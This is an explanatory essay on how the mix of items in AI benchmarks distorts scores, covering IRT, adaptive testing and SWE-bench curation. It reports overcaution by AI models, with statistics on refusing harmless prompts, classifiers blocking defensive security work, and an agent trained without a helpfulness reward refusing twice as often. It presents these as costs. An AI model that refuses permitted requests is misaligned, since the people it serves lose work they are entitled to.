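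Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, measured both faults in 21 models with public weights, using four existing prompt collections. Two of the tested models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-32B, also judged the answers. These are some of their results on OR-Bench.

| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts answered unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Falcon-3-7B | 9.47% | 0.00% |
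| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |

Falcon would rank first on a test with only harmful prompts, and DeepSeek would rank first on one with only harmless prompts. Qwen is the best of the five on any sensible combination of the two, but neither test alone would show this. Airavata refuses two in five harmless prompts and still gives unsafe answers to more than a tenth of the harmful ones. Across all 21 models, the rate of refusing harmless prompts and the rate of unsafe answers to harmful ones were almost uncorrelated (−0.03).

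The second column is less certain than the first because the two judges agreed well about over-refusal but differed substantially about which answers were unsafe. Most of the models are also small and several generations old.

In *SSP-Bench* (2026), by contrast, models that refused more harmful prompts also tended to refuse more harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.836. The newer Qwen 3.5 models scored 98–99% for safety but complied with only 78–84% of harmless borderline prompts. The two studies used different models and prompts, which may explain the disagreement. With only 21 models, one that does badly on both counts, such as Airavata, can also hide a trade-off among the rest. Tests that contain only harmful prompts are flawed either way. If the two refusal rates are unrelated, a harmful-only score gives no information about over-refusal. If *SSP-Bench* is right, the problem is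 worse, because a harmful-only ranking tends to favour the models that turn away the most legitimate users.

Measured over-refusal rates also depend on the mix of topics in a test. In *SSP-Bench*, models refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination but only 3.3% of those about illegal activities, so choosing different topics could raise or lower the overall rate by several points. Al Hasan and Biswas corrected for a related problem when they compared refusal rates for prompts about different social groups. They reweighted every group's results to the same proportions of toxic and harmless prompts, because a group that appears in more toxic prompts will have a higher refusal rate even if models treat all groups alike. For one model, the correction changed a group's rate by as much as 2.16 percentage points.

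### Refusals by deployed models

Some developers now report results on both harmful and harmless requests. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the two sets cover the same 16 policy areas and seven languages. Without added instructions, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of the harmful requests, the lowest rate among the five Claude models compared, and refused none of the harmless ones, the best result of the five. With the instructions that Anthropic gives the model on its own website, it responded harmlessly to 99.53% of the harmful requests and refused 0.34% of the harmless ones.

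Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. Suppose 1 in 100 sensitive requests is harmful. Out of 10,000 sensitive requests, the instructions would prevent about five harmful responses and cause about 34 needless refusals. Many people would accept that for questions about weapons, and fewer would for questions about medicines, but judging the trade-off requires testing harmless requests as well as harmful ones.

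When nearly every model handles harmful requests well, models differ mainly in how they handle harmless ones. *Claude Opus 4.5 Model Card Alignment and Safety*, a commentary on an earlier Claude model, made this point. The model scored 99.78% on harmful requests, and the commentary called the refusal rate on harmless ones "the real test". That rate was 0.23%, up from 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

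These percentages depend on the version of the test. In its July 2026 report on Claude Opus 5, Anthropic gave Claude Fable 5 a harmless-response rate of 98.51% on its website. The September report lists 99.54% for the same model, which lowers its apparent failure rate by more than two thirds. Anthropic attributes such differences to routine updates to the evaluation.

The 0% refusal rate also applies only to the model itself. In use, separate classifiers screen conversations with Fable 5.1 and block some of them, but Anthropic switched these off for the tests of harmful and harmless requests. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifiers block some benign work because it chose a wide safety margin for cybersecurity. The classifiers flag practically everything in its collection of harmful cybersecurity exchanges, but a classifier that blocked all security work would do the same.

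Real traffic includes the harmless cases that these tests lack, in their natural proportions. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on Anthropic's screening system, reports that one version refused 0.05% of production traffic. Some of those refusals were presumably justified, so the share of all requests wrongly refused is probably lower. But an average over all traffic can hide a high refusal rate for a few users. If security work made up 1% of requests and the system blocked nothing else, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that it blocked 5% of security work.

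Anthropic therefore looks at that group separately. It sampled cybersecurity conversations with two earlier models, had a language model pick out the purely defensive ones, and counted how many each set of classifiers would block. Fable 5.1's classifiers blocked significantly fewer than Fable 5's but more than Opus 5's. The sample is close to real use, but it depends on how the language model labelled conversations, and it would miss people who had given up on using Claude for defensive work.

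### Questions that always have an answer

Many tests of knowledge contain only questions with a known answer and give no credit for "I don't know". If a model has a probability *p* of guessing right, guessing earns *p* marks on average and abstaining earns none, so the model should guess however slim its chances. Such a test can't distinguish a model that can identify questions it is likely to get wrong from one that invents an answer.

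A penalty for wrong answers reduces the incentive to guess. If a wrong answer loses *k* marks, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). A model should therefore answer only if it is more than 50% sure when the penalty is one mark, and more than 75% sure when the penalty is three.

Anthropic applies a one-mark penalty for each incorrect answer on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual questions on 41 topics that models answer from memory. The score is the share of correct answers minus the share of incorrect ones, and abstentions count as zero. Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, scored 0.57, slightly below its predecessor, Mythos 5, though within the margin of error. It abstained less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct and more incorrect answers. Ordinary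 accuracy, which counts only correct answers, would have shown an improvement.

Models with quite different records can still get the same net score. A model that answers 57% of the questions correctly and abstains on the rest scores 0.57, as does one that never abstains and gets 78.5% right and 21.5% wrong. Someone using a model to draft ideas might prefer the second, and someone checking drug doses the first, so the shares of correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions are more useful than the net score alone. The net score also doesn't show whether a model would change its threshold for answering if the penalty changed. A model that answers whenever it is at least 60% sure does well under the one-mark penalty, but would lose marks under a penalty of three if it kept that threshold.

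A test may also lack questions that have no answer, either because they rest on a false premise or because they ask for something the source doesn't contain, and better marking doesn't supply them. In 2018, Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang created SQuAD 2.0 by adding more than 50,000 unanswerable questions to a well-known reading test, worded to resemble the answerable ones. A strong system of the time scored 86% on the original test and 66% on the new one. On the original, it could score well by picking the most plausible phrase in a passage, without checking whether the passage contained the answer. However, unanswerable questions also let a model earn marks by giving the same response every time. If they make up half of a test, a model that always abstains gets half marks.

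### Diagnosis from puzzle cases

The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes detailed accounts of patients whose illness was hard to identify. In 2025, Microsoft used 304 of these cases to test its diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, which asks questions, orders tests and then gives a diagnosis. Its accuracy was about 80%, compared with about 20% for a group of practising doctors.

A system that always assumed the patient had something seriously or unusually wrong would score well on such a test, although no single diagnosis would. Because the assumption is true of every patient, the system never loses marks by looking for a rare disease, and it never has to conclude that a headache is nothing serious. For the same reason, doctors who consider common explanations first, as their training encourages, may be at a disadvantage on these cases.

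Including healthy and routine patients would show how often the system finds a disease that isn't there. Suppose 1,000 people visit an ordinary clinic, and ten of them have a rare illness that the system recognises 80% of the time. If the system wrongly suspects such an illness in 0.5% of the others, it makes eight correct diagnoses and about five false ones. If it does so in 5% of them, it makes about 50 false diagnoses, each perhaps leading to a scan or a biopsy. It would score 80% on the puzzle cases with either error rate. Healthy and routine patients also matter for measuring cost, because knowing when to stop ordering tests is most valuable when the patient has no disease to find.

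Adding routine patients to a test also requires a different question, because "What is the diagnosis?" presumes that there is one. *AcuityBench* tests how well models judge the urgency of a patient's need for care, which applies to minor complaints too. Its results can therefore show both the emergencies that a model rates as less urgent than they are and the minor complaints that it rates as more urgent. Radiology test sets often contain a far higher proportion of disease than is found in a clinic, but they normally include some healthy patients so that researchers can count false alarms as well as missed disease.

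### Forecasts of events that rarely happen

Forecasting tests often ask whether some notable event will happen before a deadline, and most such events don't. Splitting one question into several can add to the imbalance. "Which of these ten candidates will win?" becomes ten yes-or-no questions, nine of which must resolve "no". If 90% of a set resolves "no", a program that always answers "no" is 90% accurate.

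Forecasters usually give probabilities, and the common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. If a share π of the questions resolves "yes", always answering π scores π(1 − π), which is 0.09 when π is 10%. On that set, a model that scores 0.08 has only 11% less error than the constant 10% forecast, although it seems far better than the 50% forecast. On a set with equal numbers of each outcome, the best constant forecast scores 0.25, so a score of 0.08 would be 68% lower.

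The few questions that resolve "yes" show whether a forecaster can anticipate unusual events. A tester can report the average probability the forecaster gave to events that happened and the average it gave to events that didn't. These two averages are equal for a forecaster that gives every question the same probability.

Balancing the outcomes would be a mistake, though, because selecting on the result penalises accurate forecasts. Suppose each event has a 10% chance, and a forecaster correctly says 10% for all of them. If the tester afterwards picks equal numbers that did and didn't happen, this forecaster's Brier score is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.41, much worse than the coin-flipper's. If a mostly-"no" set matches the questions people ask, the tester should instead report the constant forecast's score beside the model's. The constant should come from earlier questions, because nobody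 knows the share of "yes" outcomes in advance.

### When a one-sided test is a fair stress test

Leaving out all or most of one kind of case can be sensible. Someone who wants to know which manipulations fool a detector learns more from difficult fakes than from many ordinary photographs. Deshmukh and colleagues defend VendorBench-100 on these grounds. They describe it as a diagnostic stress test, not an estimate of accuracy in the field, and want to enlarge it without adding easy images that would make the results less informative.

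This defence works better for bad scores than for good ones. Opus missed 51 of 79 difficult fakes, which is a real weakness no matter how many photographs the test left out. Airavata's unsafe answers would be just as unsafe if nobody had counted its refusals. A good score is ambiguous, because the system may have recognised the cases or may give every item the answer that is correct for most of them. A one-sided test can therefore justify rejecting a system or repairing a fault, but approving a system, or ranking it above another, requires a test that includes the other kind of case.

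The test maker also has to report what the test leaves out. If a test contains only harmful requests, its result can be reported as "refused 99% of harmful requests" but not as "99% safe and helpful." In Yu and colleagues' review of 210 safety benchmarks, only 72 (34%) specified which risks they did not cover. That count is about kinds of risk rather than harmless cases in particular, but it suggests that readers often have to work out a test's limits for themselves.

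Developers who train a model to do well on a one-sided test can teach it to make errors that the test doesn't measure. In a small demonstration, *SafeSearch* trained one search agent with rewards for both safety and helpfulness and another without the helpfulness reward. On 300 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, the second agent refused more than twice as often as the first, whose refusal rate was below 15%. Some of those refusals were debatable, since the marking scheme counted an answer as a refusal even when it offered a useful, safer alternative.

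Even careful authors can use stress test results to make claims about everyday use. Deshmukh and colleagues write that Neural Defend and one other commercial service are the only detectors that an organisation could plausibly trust without human review. Neural Defend wrongly flagged three of the 21 real photographs, or 14%. On a platform where 1% of images are fake, that rate would produce about 14 false alarms for every correct one. Twenty-one photographs are too few to establish the rate (a 95% interval runs from about 3% to 36%), but even at 3% there would be three false alarms for each fake it caught.

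## How the spread of difficulty moves scores and rankings

Changing the share of easy items in a test can change which system ranks first. Suppose model A solves 98% of easy items and 40% of hard ones, while model B solves 94% of easy items and 60% of hard ones. Model A scores higher overall only if more than five-sixths of the items are easy.

| Share of easy items | Model A | Model B | Result |
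|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 92.2% | 90.6% | A leads by 1.6 points |
| 83.3% | 88.3% | 88.3% | Tie |
| 40% | 63.2% | 73.6% | B leads by 10.4 points |

System A scores 4 points higher than System B on easy items, and B scores 20 points higher on hard ones, so A leads overall only when a test has more than five easy items for every hard one. A firm whose questions are nearly all easy is better served by A, and a firm with mostly hard questions by B, so a single leaderboard ranking can't suit both.

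Real items don't come labelled "easy" or "hard", so a tester who wants to check for this problem has to measure difficulty first.

### Measuring ability and difficulty on one scale

The share of models that fail an item is a poor measure of its difficulty because it depends on which models tried the item. An item that half of strong models fail is harder than one that half of weak models fail. Item response theory (IRT) deals with this by estimating test takers' ability and item difficulty together. Psychologists developed it for exams, and researchers have since applied it to fingerprint examiners and AI models.

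The simplest version is the one-parameter logistic model (1PL), also called the Rasch model. Write θ for a system's ability and *b* for an item's difficulty. Then

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

The chance of success is 50% if ability equals difficulty, 73% if ability is one unit higher, 88% if two and 95% if three. Each additional unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. For multiple-choice items, analysts usually add a minimum chance to account for lucky guesses.

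Fitting starts from a table with a row for each model, a column for each item, and a 1 for each right answer and a 0 for each wrong one. A program then estimates the abilities and difficulties that make this table most probable. Suppose three items have known difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and a model solves two of them. The best-fitting ability is the one at which the expected number of correct answers is also two. This is about θ = 0.8, where the model's chances of solving the items are 86%, 69% and 45%, which add up to 2.0. The program estimates an item's difficulty in the same way, by matching the expected number of models that solve it to the actual number, though in practice it has to estimate abilities and difficulties together. Only the difference between ability and difficulty affects the predictions, so the analyst also has to choose where zero lies.

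In this example, it makes no difference which two items the model solved. Under the 1PL, if all models answer the same items, ranking them by ability gives the same order as ranking them by accuracy.

The two-parameter version (2PL) adds a discrimination parameter, *a*, for how sharply an item separates stronger models from weaker ones:

chance of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^−a(θ − b))

If an item's discrimination, *a*, is 2, a model one unit below the item's difficulty has a 12% chance of answering correctly, and a model one unit above it has an 88% chance. If *a* is 0.5, the chances are 38% and 62%, so the answer is weak evidence of which model is stronger. The fit therefore gives more weight to items with high discrimination, and two models with the same accuracy can get different ability estimates. *Position* (2025), a paper on what AI tests assume about capability, warns that readers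 can misinterpret scores if they aren't told that the meaning has changed. Items with a wrong answer key tend to discriminate badly, so the weighting helps by reducing their influence.

The 2PL's extra parameter also requires more data. For most of their 25 benchmarks, Sun and colleagues had only 12 models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters. The 1PL did better on 21 of the benchmarks by a standard criterion that penalises complexity, and on the other four the 2PL estimates were unreliable. The 1PL difficulty estimates were fairly stable, correlating with the originals at 0.91 or higher when any one of the 12 models was left out.

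Under both formulas, a model with higher ability has a higher predicted chance of success on every item, as Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*. Neither formula can therefore describe models A and B, because A is better on easy items and B on hard ones. If both models took the whole test, the 1PL would rank A higher on the mostly easy version and B higher on the mostly hard one, as accuracy does.

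Luo and colleagues show that models with nearly equal total scores can have different strengths. On BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of reasoning tasks, the 70-billion-parameter models OpenBuddy and Smaug differed by seven correct answers out of 5,761. OpenBuddy was better at putting adjectives in the right order, and Smaug was better at logic puzzles about three objects. In another pair, one model did about 30 points better than the other on a group of items whose correct answer was A, and about 35 points worse on those whose answer was C. The researchers extended the 1PL with a map on which a model does better on items that lie closer to it, and added terms for each model's success with particular correct answers. Removing those terms from the score moved two models that were only 14 correct answers apart hundreds of places in opposite directions in a ranking of 1,348 models.

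These differences come from the kind of task or the form of the answer rather than from difficulty. IRT can model several abilities, and *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) describes versions in which strength in one ability makes up for weakness in another, as when someone recognises a friend by voice in the dark. But such models need a lot of data. Sun and colleagues fitted models with two and three abilities to 15 of their smaller benchmarks, and most of the fits did not reach stable values.

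### How far a test is from its target

Once each item has a difficulty value, a tester can measure how far the spread of difficulties is from the target. Sun and colleagues, whose target was an even spread, sorted the items by difficulty, paired each with the difficulty it would have at the same rank under the target, and averaged the differences within the pairs. This average is the Wasserstein distance, sometimes called the earth mover's distance because it measures how much has to move and how far.

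If five items have difficulties of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1, their distance from an even spread (0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9) is the average of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.1, which is 0.22. Among the 25 benchmarks, this distance ranged from 0.036 for CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research, to 0.178 for the school questions in ScienceQA. The ten benchmarks at or above 0.10 include MATH-500 (0.164) and the programming test HumanEval (0.148). The cut-off is arbitrary, and one set of logic puzzles fell just below it at 0.099, a difference well within the uncertainty of the estimates.

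The distance puts a limit on how much the wrong spread can distort a comparison. Let *L* be the most that the gap between two models can change per unit of difficulty. Then

|gap on the test − gap under the target| ≤ L × distance

If the gap between the two models under the target is larger than the limit on the right-hand side, the test must rank them correctly, apart from sampling error. For example, suppose easy items sit at 0 and hard ones at 1, and model A's lead over model B changes steadily from +4 points to −20, so *L* is 24 points. If the test is 90% easy and the target 40% easy, half of the items must move the full length of the scale, so the distance is 0.5 and the limit is 12 points. The actual change, from A leading by 1.6 points to B leading by 10.4, is exactly 12. B's lead under the target is smaller than the limit, so the formula could not rule out a reversal.

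In practice, *L* is hard to find because it depends on how both models perform at each level of difficulty, and someone who had those results could calculate the score under the target directly. The bound is more useful as a warning that the ranking is least secure when the distance is large and the models have different strengths.

The reported distances also depend heavily on using an even spread as the target. Sun and colleagues defend this choice for a tester who knows that one model is better on average across the scale but not where its advantage lies. An even spread is sure to preserve that average advantage, while any other target might give low weight to the levels where the advantage lies and so understate it. But most testers know something about the intended use. A customer-service assistant, for example, gets mostly routine questions, so a test with as many items at the hardest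 levels as at the easiest would represent its work poorly.

The distance also depends on the scale, which runs from each benchmark's own easiest item to its own hardest. A children's arithmetic test and an olympiad paper could both have a distance of zero, so a low distance doesn't mean that a test has the right difficulty for a given purpose. One extreme item can also stretch the scale. Removing the hardest of the five items above and rescaling the others cuts the distance from 0.22 to 0.08.

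A tester with a target spread of difficulty can move a benchmark toward it by dropping items from overcrowded levels. Sun and colleagues tried this with eight mathematics benchmarks, aiming for an even spread, and compared each resulting ranking of 12 models with the ranking from the other seven benchmarks. The average rank correlation rose from 0.890 to 0.930, while dropping the same number of items at random gave 0.895. One benchmark, Minerva-Math, accounted for 60% of the gain, and three others did not improve. The mathematics tests agreed more closely with one another, but they may all differ from real use in the same ways.

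### Improvements that fall between the items

A benchmark may also have no items over part of the scale. The five-item example has a gap of 0.7 between its fourth and fifth items. If training improved a model only on problems in that range, the model's score would stay the same.

Sun and colleagues prove that if an improvement covers a range of difficulty no wider than the largest gap, no analysis of the results is guaranteed to do better than chance at detecting it, however often the model repeats the test. If the range is wider, it must contain at least one item, and enough repetitions will reveal the improvement. Eight of the 25 benchmarks have a gap of at least a tenth of their scale. The 2024 edition of AIME, a school mathematics competition whose 30 problems developers often use to monitor training, has a largest gap of 0.179, and its five largest gaps cover half of the scale. HumanEval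 has a gap of 0.165 even though it has 164 items.

This worst case is probably uncommon. The theorem allows a model to improve at one level of difficulty without changing just above or below it. That can't happen under the 1PL, which Sun and colleagues used to estimate the difficulties, because higher ability raises the chance of success on every item. Progress centred on a gap would then slightly raise scores on the items on either side. The gaps are a more realistic concern when training targets a narrow kind of problem.

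Sun and colleagues had a language model rewrite existing items to fill gaps in the range of difficulty. They estimated each new item's difficulty from the answers of models whose abilities they had already estimated, and kept the items nearest the middle of a gap. People checked the items before they were added. Adding three items to each benchmark shrank the combined size of its three largest gaps by 21% to 39%.

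### Near ties

Even a test with the right spread of difficulty may not show which of two similar models is better. In *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?*, Zheng and Yang (2026) changed the items in five benchmarks while keeping their difficulty roughly the same.

Zheng and Yang started from the fact that some items favour one family of models, such as Llama or Qwen, over another family of equal overall ability. Psychologists call this differential item functioning. Zheng and Yang divided the items in each subject or task into up to four levels of difficulty, and kept the half at each level that least favoured one family over another. They weighted these items so that every subject and level counted as much as before. To avoid circular results, they chose the items using models from half of the publishers, whether organisations or individuals,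 and compared the rankings of models from the other half. As a control, they drew 1,000 random selections of items with the same size and composition.

A near tie here is a pair of models from different families whose original scores were within one percentage point.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation with full test | Near ties reversed by chosen items | Near ties reversed by random items |
|---|---|---|---|
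| MMLU-Pro | 0.924 | 47.1% | 18.5% |
| BBH | 0.915 | 42.1% | 25.2% |
| MMLU | 0.930 | 40.7% | 16.3% |
| HellaSwag | 0.948 | 30.9% | 11.4% |
| WinoGrande | 0.900 | 33.8% | 34.7% |

The overall rankings hardly changed. Among all pairs from different families, only 2.5% to 4.2% swapped places. But on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, nearly half of the near ties reversed, so the original order predicted the new one little better than chance. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, near ties reversed as often with random items as with chosen ones, because they were already fragile and removing favouritism made no measurable difference.

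No model family gained consistently across the benchmarks, and Zheng and Yang don't claim that their selected items measure ability better than the full set. When they adjusted for ability differently, the excess over random selection in the four affected benchmarks fell from 17–29 points to 8–23. The family labels come from the models' names, which are a rough guide to their training. Still, at least three in ten near ties reversed in each of the five benchmarks, which is a good reason to treat a lead of less than one point as a tie until someone has tested the lead on a different selection of items.

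### Choosing items to suit the model

When all models take the same test, many items give little information about any given model's ability, because that model is almost certain to get them right or wrong. Computerised exams for people often adapt to the candidate instead, giving harder questions after correct answers and easier ones after mistakes.

Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, applied this idea to language models. They fitted the 2PL to the results of 102 models on six benchmarks. To test a new model, their program estimates its ability from the answers so far, picks the unused item that would be most informative at that ability, and updates the estimate after the answer. It repeats this until it has used a set number of items. The measure of how informative an item is, called Fisher information, is

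information = a² × p × (1 − p)

where *p* is the chance that the model solves the item. For an item with *a* = 1, this is 0.25 when *p* is 50% but only about 0.05 when *p* is 95%. About five easy items are therefore needed to learn as much as from one well-matched item. Items that discriminate poorly have a low *a*, so the program rarely picks them. In tests with 100 items from MMLU, it picked a mislabelled question about once in 100 tests, whereas random selection picked one in most tests.

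The items that best measure a weak model can be quite different from those that best measure a strong one. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) selected the half of the items in MGSM, a multilingual arithmetic test, that were most informative at a low ability level, and the half that were most informative at a high one. Of all the items selected, 23% were in both halves, compared with about 33% expected for two random halves.

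Hofmann and colleagues tested their method on six models, using copies saved at different stages of training. They measured rank distance, the average number of places by which a model's rank on one benchmark differed from its rank on another benchmark of similar skills. They also measured how much a model's score fluctuated during training, by dividing the total of all its rises and falls by its net change. A score that rose steadily would get about 1. Lower values are better on both measures.

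| Method | Rank distance, 10 items | Rank distance, 500 items | Fluctuation, 10 items | Fluctuation, 500 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 20.0 | 9.1 | 29.0 | 10.2 |
| Random items, ability | 14.1 | 8.4 | 18.2 | 10.9 |
| Adaptive items, ability | 10.1 | 8.3 | 10.7 | 4.9 |

Ten adaptively chosen items did almost as well as 500 random ones scored by accuracy. The middle row shows that scoring by ability instead of accuracy accounts for most of the improvement in rank distance, while choosing items adaptively accounts for most of the reduction in fluctuation when there are many items. With 500 items, adaptive choice barely improves rank distance because random selection already includes enough informative items. Adaptive testing also showed progress later in training. Over the last 30% of one model's training, its accuracy on HellaSwag stayed level while its estimated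 ability continued to rise.

The six models were much weaker than today's leading systems. The method could work less well for stronger models because all items that none of the 102 models solved have the same estimated difficulty, so the program can't rank them. Hofmann and colleagues therefore recommend refitting the difficulties regularly with newer models.

Accuracy also loses its ordinary meaning on an adaptive test. The test gives each model items it has about an even chance of solving, so a weak model and a strong one may both get about half of them right. The estimates of their abilities can still be compared, but neither percentage describes how often the model would fail at anything else. The same is true when items are chosen less systematically, such as by keeping only those that current models fail.

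### From ability to success in use

Ability scores remove some of the dependence on the item mix. *Evaluating General-Purpose AI with Psychometrics* (2023) recommends them because they make systems comparable even when they have taken different items. Suppose one model gets 84% on a test whose items all have difficulty −1, and another gets 50% on items of difficulty 1. Under the 1PL, their abilities are about 0.7 and 1, so the model with the lower percentage is stronger. This comparison works only if both tests are on the same scale, which requires some shared items or some models that took both tests.

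The same property helps with missing answers. *GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) reports results on 820 problems that require several kinds of reasoning. At the highest thinking setting of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, 2.3% of attempts failed for technical reasons, such as truncated or empty replies. Counting these as wrong put the model's average below its average at the next setting down. The ability score leaves them out, and on that score the higher setting came out ahead. Patel and colleagues also corrected for the leniency of the five language models that marked the answers, whose raw scores differed by up to 8.2 points. Leaving out technical failures makes sense for measuring reasoning ability, but an empty reply is still a failure for the customer who receives it.

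Converting an ability score into a success rate requires averaging the chance of success over the difficulties of the tasks in the target population. For example, the 1PL gives a model with an ability of 1 success rates of 95%, 73% and 27% on tasks of difficulty −2, 0 and 2. In a job where these tasks make up 80%, 10% and 10% of the work, the model succeeds 86% of the time. The same model succeeds 54% of the time in a job where they make up 20%, 30% and 50%.

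The difficulty of real tasks is rarely known. A firm could estimate it by giving a sample of its tasks to several models of known ability and marking the results, much as Sun and colleagues did for their rewritten items. IRT adds little for those models, because the marked sample already gives their success rates. IRT is more useful for predicting how a new model would do on the same tasks before anyone runs it on them.

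Such a prediction can be badly wrong if the new model has an unusual pattern of strengths. Suppose a tester finds that A solves 98% of easy items and B solves 94%, but has tested only B on hard items, where it solves 60%. Under the 1PL, A's odds of success should be about three times B's at every difficulty, so the tester would predict that A solves 82% of hard items, when it actually solves 40%.

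## Why test makers choose balanced, easy or failed items

A test drawn at random from the cases a system will handle in use would have the right mix of items, but test makers often have reasons to choose a different mix. Some of these reasons are documented, because test makers have published how and why they chose their items. Others are inferred from statistics or from commercial interest.

### Enough positive cases to measure

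Random sampling gives an imprecise estimate of sensitivity when positive cases are rare. At a base rate of 1%, a sample of 1,000 items contains about 10 positive cases. If a detector flags eight of them, its measured sensitivity is 80%, but the 95% interval runs from about 49% to 94%, so the detector might miss anywhere from one in seventeen attacks to half of them. With 500 positive cases and the same measured sensitivity, the interval is about 76% to 83%.

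The width of the interval depends on the number of positive cases, not on the size of the whole test. The standard error, which is roughly the typical distance between a measured sensitivity *s* and the true one, is √(s(1 − s)/n) for *n* positive cases. Increasing the positive cases from 10 to 500 reduces it from 12.6 percentage points to 1.8. The false-positive rate becomes a little less certain because negative cases fall from 990 to 500. For a rate of 5%, its standard error grows from 0.7 points to 1.0.

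Random sampling could also supply 500 positive cases, but the tester would need about 50,000 items. If an expert takes five minutes to label each item, labeling them all would take over 4,000 hours, compared with 83 for a balanced test of 1,000 items. To save that time, the tester has to get positive cases some other way, such as taking them from records of past attacks or making them up, and those cases may not be typical.

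A balanced test is a poorer choice if the tester mainly wants to estimate precision. The odds that an alarm is right depend on *s*/*f*, where *s* is the sensitivity and *f* is the false-positive rate. When *f* is small, a small error in it changes the ratio a lot. For a detector with 80% sensitivity and a 5% false-positive rate, a test of 1,000 items estimates *s*/*f* best with about 100 positive cases and 900 negative ones. The 95% interval then extends from the estimate by a factor of about 1.35 in each direction. The factor is about 1.47 for a balanced test, only slightly better than about 1.5 for a random sample with 10 positive cases.

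This arithmetic gives test makers a good reason to add positive cases, though we are inferring that it explains their choices. An even split is also convenient because test makers don't need to know the real base rate, and accuracy is easy to interpret when a program that always gives the same answer scores 50%. Reweighting can correct for the extra positive cases afterwards if they resemble real ones.

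### Clear answers and short tasks

Real work includes vague requests, jobs with several acceptable results and projects that take weeks. These are expensive to mark, and two markers may disagree. *The Benchmark Ceiling* observes that benchmark designers typically pick clearly answerable items with verifiable answers.

Makers of very hard tests also choose items that are easy to score. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) collected 2,500 expert-level questions and required each to have an unambiguous, easily verifiable answer. According to *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a model answers FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, by submitting a short program that returns a result, often a whole number. A computer can check the result in seconds, but the format excludes problems whose answer is a proof. Makers of safety tests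 show a similar preference. Of the 210 benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% cover only risks that the makers had defined in advance, mostly through fixed prompts that are easy to score.

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, which was for some time the standard test of AI programming. It derives from SWE-bench, which appeared in 2023 and takes its tasks from twelve open-source Python projects. Each task pairs a reported problem with the change that fixed it. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and writes its own fix. The fix passes if it satisfies a set of automatic checks that the model never sees.

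OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of these tasks, with three reviewing each task. They graded how vague the report was and how likely the checks were to reject a correct fix. OpenAI dropped a task if any reviewer found a serious fault. Reviewers flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague reports and 61.1% for unfair checks. Together with a few other faults, these problems led OpenAI to remove 68.3% of the tasks. It kept 500 of the remaining 540 or so. OpenAI acknowledges that this rule also removed some good tasks.

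The developers also estimated how long an experienced engineer would need for each task. In the original sample, 22% of the tasks would take an hour or more. In the final set, 45 of the 500 (9%) would, even though OpenAI included as many long tasks as it could. These figures imply that about 12% of the long tasks passed the review, compared with about 37% of the shorter ones. This is probably because a long task has more requirements, so there are more chances that the report omits one or that the checks accept only one particular solution.

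Most of the surviving tasks are small. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, report that 39% were estimated to take under 15 minutes and 52% between 15 minutes and an hour. Only three were estimated to take more than four hours. The human fixes for the under-15-minute tasks changed five lines of code on average. But the estimates may be too low. When METR, which measures what AI agents can do, had engineers carry out four of the "under 15 minutes" tasks, the tasks took 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes.

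The review doubled the score of GPT-4o, OpenAI's leading model at the time, from 16% to 33.2%. OpenAI grants that part of the rise may reflect an easier test rather than a fairer one, because the new test has a larger share of short tasks. But scores also rose among tasks with similar estimated times, which a change in the mix of times alone would not cause. By contrast, on SWE-bench Lite, a subset its makers chose to be easier, scores within each time band stayed about the same.

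The weighted-average formula implies that GPT-4o solved roughly 8% of the tasks the review removed, if the 500 tasks are typical of those the review kept. Some of the removed tasks were therefore possible, even for a 2024 model. The review corrected many unfair failures, but it also moved the test toward short, well-described problems. Brand and Denain call the result a somewhat biased subset of real programming, in which engineers often have to work out what the person reporting a problem wants.

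### The interest in high scores

Developers publish test results when they release a model, and *The Benchmark Ceiling* notes that the scores appear in press releases and regulatory filings. A developer therefore has an incentive to prefer tests on which its models do well. There is less evidence that this incentive affects which items go into a test.

A developer and an outside evaluator can report very different scores on the same benchmark. OpenAI reported that o3-mini, one of its models from early 2025, solved over 32% of FrontierMath with a programming tool. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* recounts that Epoch AI measured 11% with its own software. OpenAI may have used a better setup, which could explain much of the gap. Nothing here suggests that anyone picked easy problems.

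OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solved 18% of those problems and 50% of the ones Epoch held back. The sets are small and may differ in difficulty, but the results show no sign that access helped the model.

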